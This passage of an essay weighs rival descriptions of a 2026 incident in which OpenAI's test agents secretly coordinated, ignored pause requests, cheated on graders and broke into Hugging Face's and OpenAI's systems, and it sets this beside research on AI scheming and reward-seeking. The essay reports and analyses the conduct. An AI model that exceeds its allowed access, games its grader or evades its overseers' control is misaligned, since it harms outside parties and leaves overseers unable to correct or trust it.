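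The first objection is that people respond easily to superficial signs of an agent. Macrine (2026) argues that, throughout human evolution, only living creatures that had to keep themselves alive could converse fluently. Language models now converse without bodies to maintain, but people's brains still treat the conversation as evidence of an agent. On this hypothesis, people will keep responding this way even when they know the system has no mind, so warnings and lessons will not be enough. Macrine therefore recommends changing the interface instead of trying to educate users.

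Macrine's objection is strongest against systems that sound like agents but do not behave like them, and Bridewell's proposal is meant to avoid that mismatch. The two could agree on a system whose manner leads people to expect only what it does. Neither offers an experiment to show which designs do this, but a simulatability test would. Researchers could give people different versions of an interface, ask them to predict what the system will do in unfamiliar situations, and record their accuracy and confidence. A version that raised their confidence but not their accuracy, as the explanations did in Hong and Roth's study, would be a bad design even if people liked it.

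Suppose a hospital robot says, "I'm trying to get to the pharmacy." Staff who believe this will expect it to take another corridor when it meets a locked door. If it does, they can leave it alone. If it stops and waits until somebody moves it, being told that it follows the yellow line would have helped them more.

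## One incident described in rival ways

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model, which was taking a test of hacking skill under reduced safeguards. Agents that were supposed to work alone had been leaving one another messages in a shared internal system since May. Repairs in early July happened to wipe the messages, but the agents started leaving them again on July 8. Over the next few days they got into Hugging Face's systems, and later into part of OpenAI's own. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

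OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day. Most people who then argued about the incident accepted the facts in these reports but disagreed about whether to describe the agents as a society, as software or as the product of their makers' choices.

### Five descriptions

*The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is the most widely read account. It describes three secret AI "civilizations", each rising after the last had been wiped out. Patel compared two leading agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great, and wrote that others became "giddy with excitement" when they found the messages. He later defended this language in an addendum, quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. He said that he would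 call an alien species that behaved this way a civilization, and that nobody could make sense of the behaviour without concepts such as intention and collaboration.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, called Patel's account "dangerously misleading". Marcus (2026), *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprints the core of his objection. Seth wrote that agents do not experience, assume, want or figure out anything, and that they follow their code as water runs down a slope. He thought Patel's wording would distract people from OpenAI's poor isolation and testing, lead them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights.

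In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) argued that people predict agents much better by treating them as human-like than by treating them as "stochastic parrots", systems that only recombine their training text. He listed four kinds of behaviour from the incident: agents gave up their own runs for the good of the group, worked on tasks that did not benefit them, divided into planners and executors, and sometimes argued or refused to help. He wrote that people who think of agents as ordinary programs, rather than as broadly human-like, need a new theory for each of these.

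The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio objects specifically to *radical intentionalism*, his term for treating Dennett's intentional stance as the only explanation worth having. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'* (2026), he says that he often takes the intentional stance himself, but that relying on it alone hides the decisions that shaped the system. He gives his own explanation in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, from his newsletter Cybernetic Forests. The 1,200 agents were one model run 1,200 times, he writes, so it was no surprise that they had similar ideas. OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate, given it tasks with no known solution and left it a way to reach the internet.

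An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 2026 blamed the breach on human decisions, not rogue AI. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) addressed a similar argument to the officials now investigating OpenAI, who include a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They warned that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence for it.

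Not all of these writers made predictions or proposed remedies, so parts of the table are inferences from what they wrote.

| Description | What it would have predicted | What it explains only afterwards | Remedy it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilizations (Patel) | Agents that can communicate will form lasting groups with leaders | Which agents led, and how one group followed another | Monitor agents as groups and cut the links between them |
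| Software without experience (Seth) | Weak isolation will fail at some point | Any action at all, as the result of code | Better isolation and testing |
| Human-like agents (Goedecke) | Agents stuck on similar problems will help one another, and some will quarrel | Why a given agent joined in or refused | Prepare for agents that persuade and organise one another |
| Training and design (Salvaggio) | A model trained to find security flaws and to collaborate will do both where it can | Why agents carried on for days with nothing to gain | Change the training, the safeguards and the monitoring |
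| Human decisions (Nguyen and colleagues) | A badly supervised test will cause some kind of harm | What kind of harm, and through what behaviour | Investigate management and hold the company responsible |

### What anyone could have predicted

Patel's account is the most detailed and the hardest to test. Human civilizations include rivalry, loyalty, collapse and recovery, so almost any outcome would have fit the word "civilization". OpenAI reports that the agents got in each other's way and ignored one another's requests to pause, which fits a civilization as well as perfect coordination would have. The plainer parts of Patel's account could have supported a forecast. He says that OpenAI was training a model to keep trying when a task seemed impossible, and that it then gave the model impossible tasks. Anyone who knew both facts could have expected the agents to look for a workaround.

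Goedecke's description has a similar weakness, since it covers both the agents that cooperated and the ones that refused. To be a prediction, it would need to specify roughly how many would do each. According to Patel, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports independent investigators' estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack. If there were 20,000 agents, 6% joined the message board and 3.5% joined the attack, so a forecaster who expected any particular agent to join either one would have been wrong more than 90% of the time.

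An act that is unlikely for any one agent can be likely across the whole test. Suppose each agent independently had one chance in 10,000 of leaving the first message. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one would do it is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Real agents are less independent than this. Salvaggio points out that copies of one model tend to act alike, so running 1,000 of them can mean making the same mistake 1,000 times. Whatever independence they have ends with the first message, because other agents read it and change what they do. One agent paused over whether it was authorised to act against an outside company, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An observer who thinks of the agents as members of a group would expect this kind of influence, but the description "one model, run 1,200 times" does not by itself suggest it.

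Goedecke also says his side arguably foresaw coordinated, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009, while the other side was still mocking the idea of working agents in April 2025. The 2009 source is an online essay about how a society of ideally rational people could defend itself against barbarians. Any credit it deserves belongs to a theory of rational agents, and much of what makes people human-like is that they are not ideally rational. The 2025 example is about what agents would be able to do, and Goedecke concedes in a footnote that someone can be wrong about that and still be right about how human-like agents are.

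Salvaggio's account does better on the facts available beforehand. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised messages began as a generalisation from training in which agents were allowed to work together. It also found that attempts to probe the test environment became more common during training, which reinforced them. However, OpenAI discovered these trends by rechecking its records with monitors it had improved using hindsight. Salvaggio is right that developers who train a model to look for security flaws should be ready for it to succeed, but that is a prediction about ability. It gives no probability that the model would attack an outside company when told to use only the method it had been given.

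These findings also make Salvaggio's charge of radical intentionalism a poorer fit for OpenAI's own analysis than for some of the public talk about rogue AI. OpenAI's report describes what the agents were trying to do and then traces it to training, tasks and safeguards, the combination of stances that Salvaggio recommends. He also writes that OpenAI turned off all of the model's safety mechanisms, but OpenAI says only that it reduced them.

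Observers could best have predicted the July message board by knowing that the model had already made such a board and assuming that it would behave the same way under similar conditions. They needed no theory of agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team had noticed some of the messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not grasp what was happening, and they cleared the board and resumed testing.

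This supports the people who blame human decisions, but the model's behaviour also mattered. The same model could not have reached Hugging Face if OpenAI had sealed the test environment completely, but even the leaky environment would probably have done no harm if the model had stopped when its task proved impossible. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports the company's conclusion that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI's remedies address both and include stricter isolation, more monitoring of the agents' written reasoning and changes to training.

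Blame is a separate question. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that hype about rogue AI steers regulators toward the wrong fixes, and Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, argued that talk of civilizations distracts from OpenAI's failures. They may be right about the effect on readers, but Goedecke answers that it is a mistake to infer that OpenAI can be blamed only if the AI is mindless. If overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face, people could blame OpenAI even though interns have minds.

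### Strong and weak anthropomorphism

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. *Strong anthropomorphism* is the claim that agents have minds like human ones, with feelings and experiences. *Weak anthropomorphism* is only the claim that describing agents in terms of goals and beliefs helps people predict them. Patel's remark that an agent probably felt it had spent a week banging its head against a wall is strong anthropomorphism, but most of his addendum defends the weak kind. Seth's argument that agents are neither conscious nor alive counts against the strong claim, but in the same list he also rejects the weak one by saying that agents do not want or assume things.

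The Associated Press has done the same in its advice to journalists. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* quotes it as saying that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand." By contrast, a United Nations scientific panel's brief on the incident describes agents that set themselves dangerous sub-goals, according to the summary in Wright (2026), *Traditional Safety Measures are 'Unraveling' as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*. The panel can say this without believing that the agents feel anything.

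One episode is good evidence for weak anthropomorphism. Most of the agents on the message board had already got the correct answers to their tasks by cheating. Some had read a public description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. Many agents therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attacks did not improve their scores.

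An observer who knew only how the real grader worked would have expected the agents to stop, while one who knew that they were trying to pass and had a false belief about the grader would have expected them to continue. Unlike water running down a slope, the agents took a longer route because of something they had read. Seth can say that "belief" here means only an internal state that plays a certain role, but he would still need that state, or something very like it, to predict what the agents would do. The episode does not include a forecast, however. OpenAI learned about the belief from the agents' written reasoning after the event, and reward-seeking would explain the behaviour about as well as a persona that is anxious to pass an exam.

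Goedecke points out that people say Amazon "wants" something, or that the chess program Stockfish is trying to protect its king, without crediting either with thoughts. These examples support only the weak claim, that goal language can be useful for things that are not human-like. Nobody expects Stockfish to give up a game to help another copy of itself. Goedecke needs more than the weak claim, and his list of cooperative behaviour is meant to support an intermediate one, that agents resemble people in how they treat one another.

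The evidence for that claim can be read in other ways. In one passage that OpenAI quotes, an agent noted that helping a peer would not benefit its own task, but that the collective "may yield generic route if someone frees time". This could be altruism, a hope of sharing in a general solution, or a habit from multi-agent training. Seth mentions a similar dispute over whether agents had sacrificed themselves for the group or had nothing to lose because they were doomed anyway. Goedecke adds that anyone who expects a stochastic parrot trained on human text to act like a human already agrees with him. That makes his view very hard to refute and removes most of his disagreement with Salvaggio.

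### The lesson from ape language

Researchers have had a similar argument about animals. In the 1960s and 1970s, several groups taught chimpanzees to use signs and reported that the animals were combining them into something like sentences. In a famous story, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" at the sight of a swan. She may have been naming a new kind of animal, or signing "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. Herbert Terrace, who had raised hopes with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, reviewed his videotapes and found that Nim's signs often followed prompts from his teachers.

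Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared this episode with current research on AI *scheming*, in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They argue that the ape-language researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes. They want clearer hypotheses, proper control conditions and more care with words that imply a mind.

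The warning applies closely to the Hugging Face incident. Patel's most striking evidence is messages that somebody picked from an enormous record. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 very long transcripts with help from AI systems, which repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. Some of the main findings emerged only when OpenAI supplied more complete data. There was also no control condition, such as a matching set of agents with solvable tasks. The agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", but models trained on human writing could use such words whether or not they described anything that guided the agents' actions.

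One good reply to the warning is that a single case can be enough. A linguist needs many examples to show that a chimpanzee has grammar, but a security engineer needs only one break-in to know that the agents are capable of it. A single break-in does establish capability and danger, but it does not show why the agents broke in, which an observer must know to predict what they will do under different conditions.

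Another reply is that caution about human terms also leads to mistakes. In *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026), the philosopher Henry Shevlin of Google DeepMind says that people who think of these systems as tools will expect them to be more passive and less clever than they are. His colleague Atoosa Kasirzadeh, by contrast, wants safety researchers to drop loaded words such as "suicide". Shevlin's claim about people's expectations could be tested, but nobody has yet shown that people who use human terms predict agents' behavior better.

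The most useful reply is that AI researchers, unlike Terrace, can run the same model thousands of times and change one thing at a time. Højmark and colleagues did this by reversing what models believed about their graders, and the result is much better evidence of reward-seeking than any transcript from July.

### A record that could settle it

People who work on AI often say they expected something like this. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that developers had expected such an incident for a long time. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Hugging Face's statement that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the incident a natural result of two known facts, that models cheat on tests and have become very good at hacking, but still insists that this was a misaligned AI going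 rogue. None of these statements gives a date, a probability or a condition that would have proved it wrong.

A record that could decide between the descriptions would contain forecasts that their supporters wrote down before a test, about the same model in the same environment. The questions would have to be ones on which the descriptions disagree, and researchers could put them to agents in a properly sealed copy of the July test:

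- **The grader.** If agents learn at the start that only the final answer counts, will they stop once they have it? Agents that want a high score should stop, while agents devoted to the group should go on helping the others. A habit of probing systems might persist either way.
- **Sacrifice.** Will an agent with a good chance of finishing its own task give it up to help another? If only agents with impossible tasks do so, "has nothing to lose" is a better description than "altruistic".
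- **Training.** Will a model that has never trained with other agents still leave messages for them? OpenAI's explanation implies that this should be much rarer. On Goedecke's view, having learned from human writing might be enough.

Each forecast would need a probability. Suppose one person gives a 90% chance that a message board will appear and another gives 30%. If it appears, the result favours the first by 3 to 1, so even a well-predicted incident would leave considerable doubt. Five independent tests with the same forecasts and outcome would favour the first by 243 to 1. The 1,200 agents of July do not count as 1,200 independent tests, because they were copies of one or two models and read each other's messages.

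No public record of this kind seems to exist. The AI Incident Database has an entry on the break-in, with a timeline and later findings, but it collects events after they have happened. Forecasts of whether an AI disaster will occur would not be enough either, because people with opposite views of what agents are can agree on how likely one is. Developers are in the best position to start such a record, because they know which model they are about to test and under what conditions. OpenAI restarted its evaluations in July within days of an outage that its own agents had caused. If it had asked staff to write down what those agents would do next, someone might have found out what they had already been doing.
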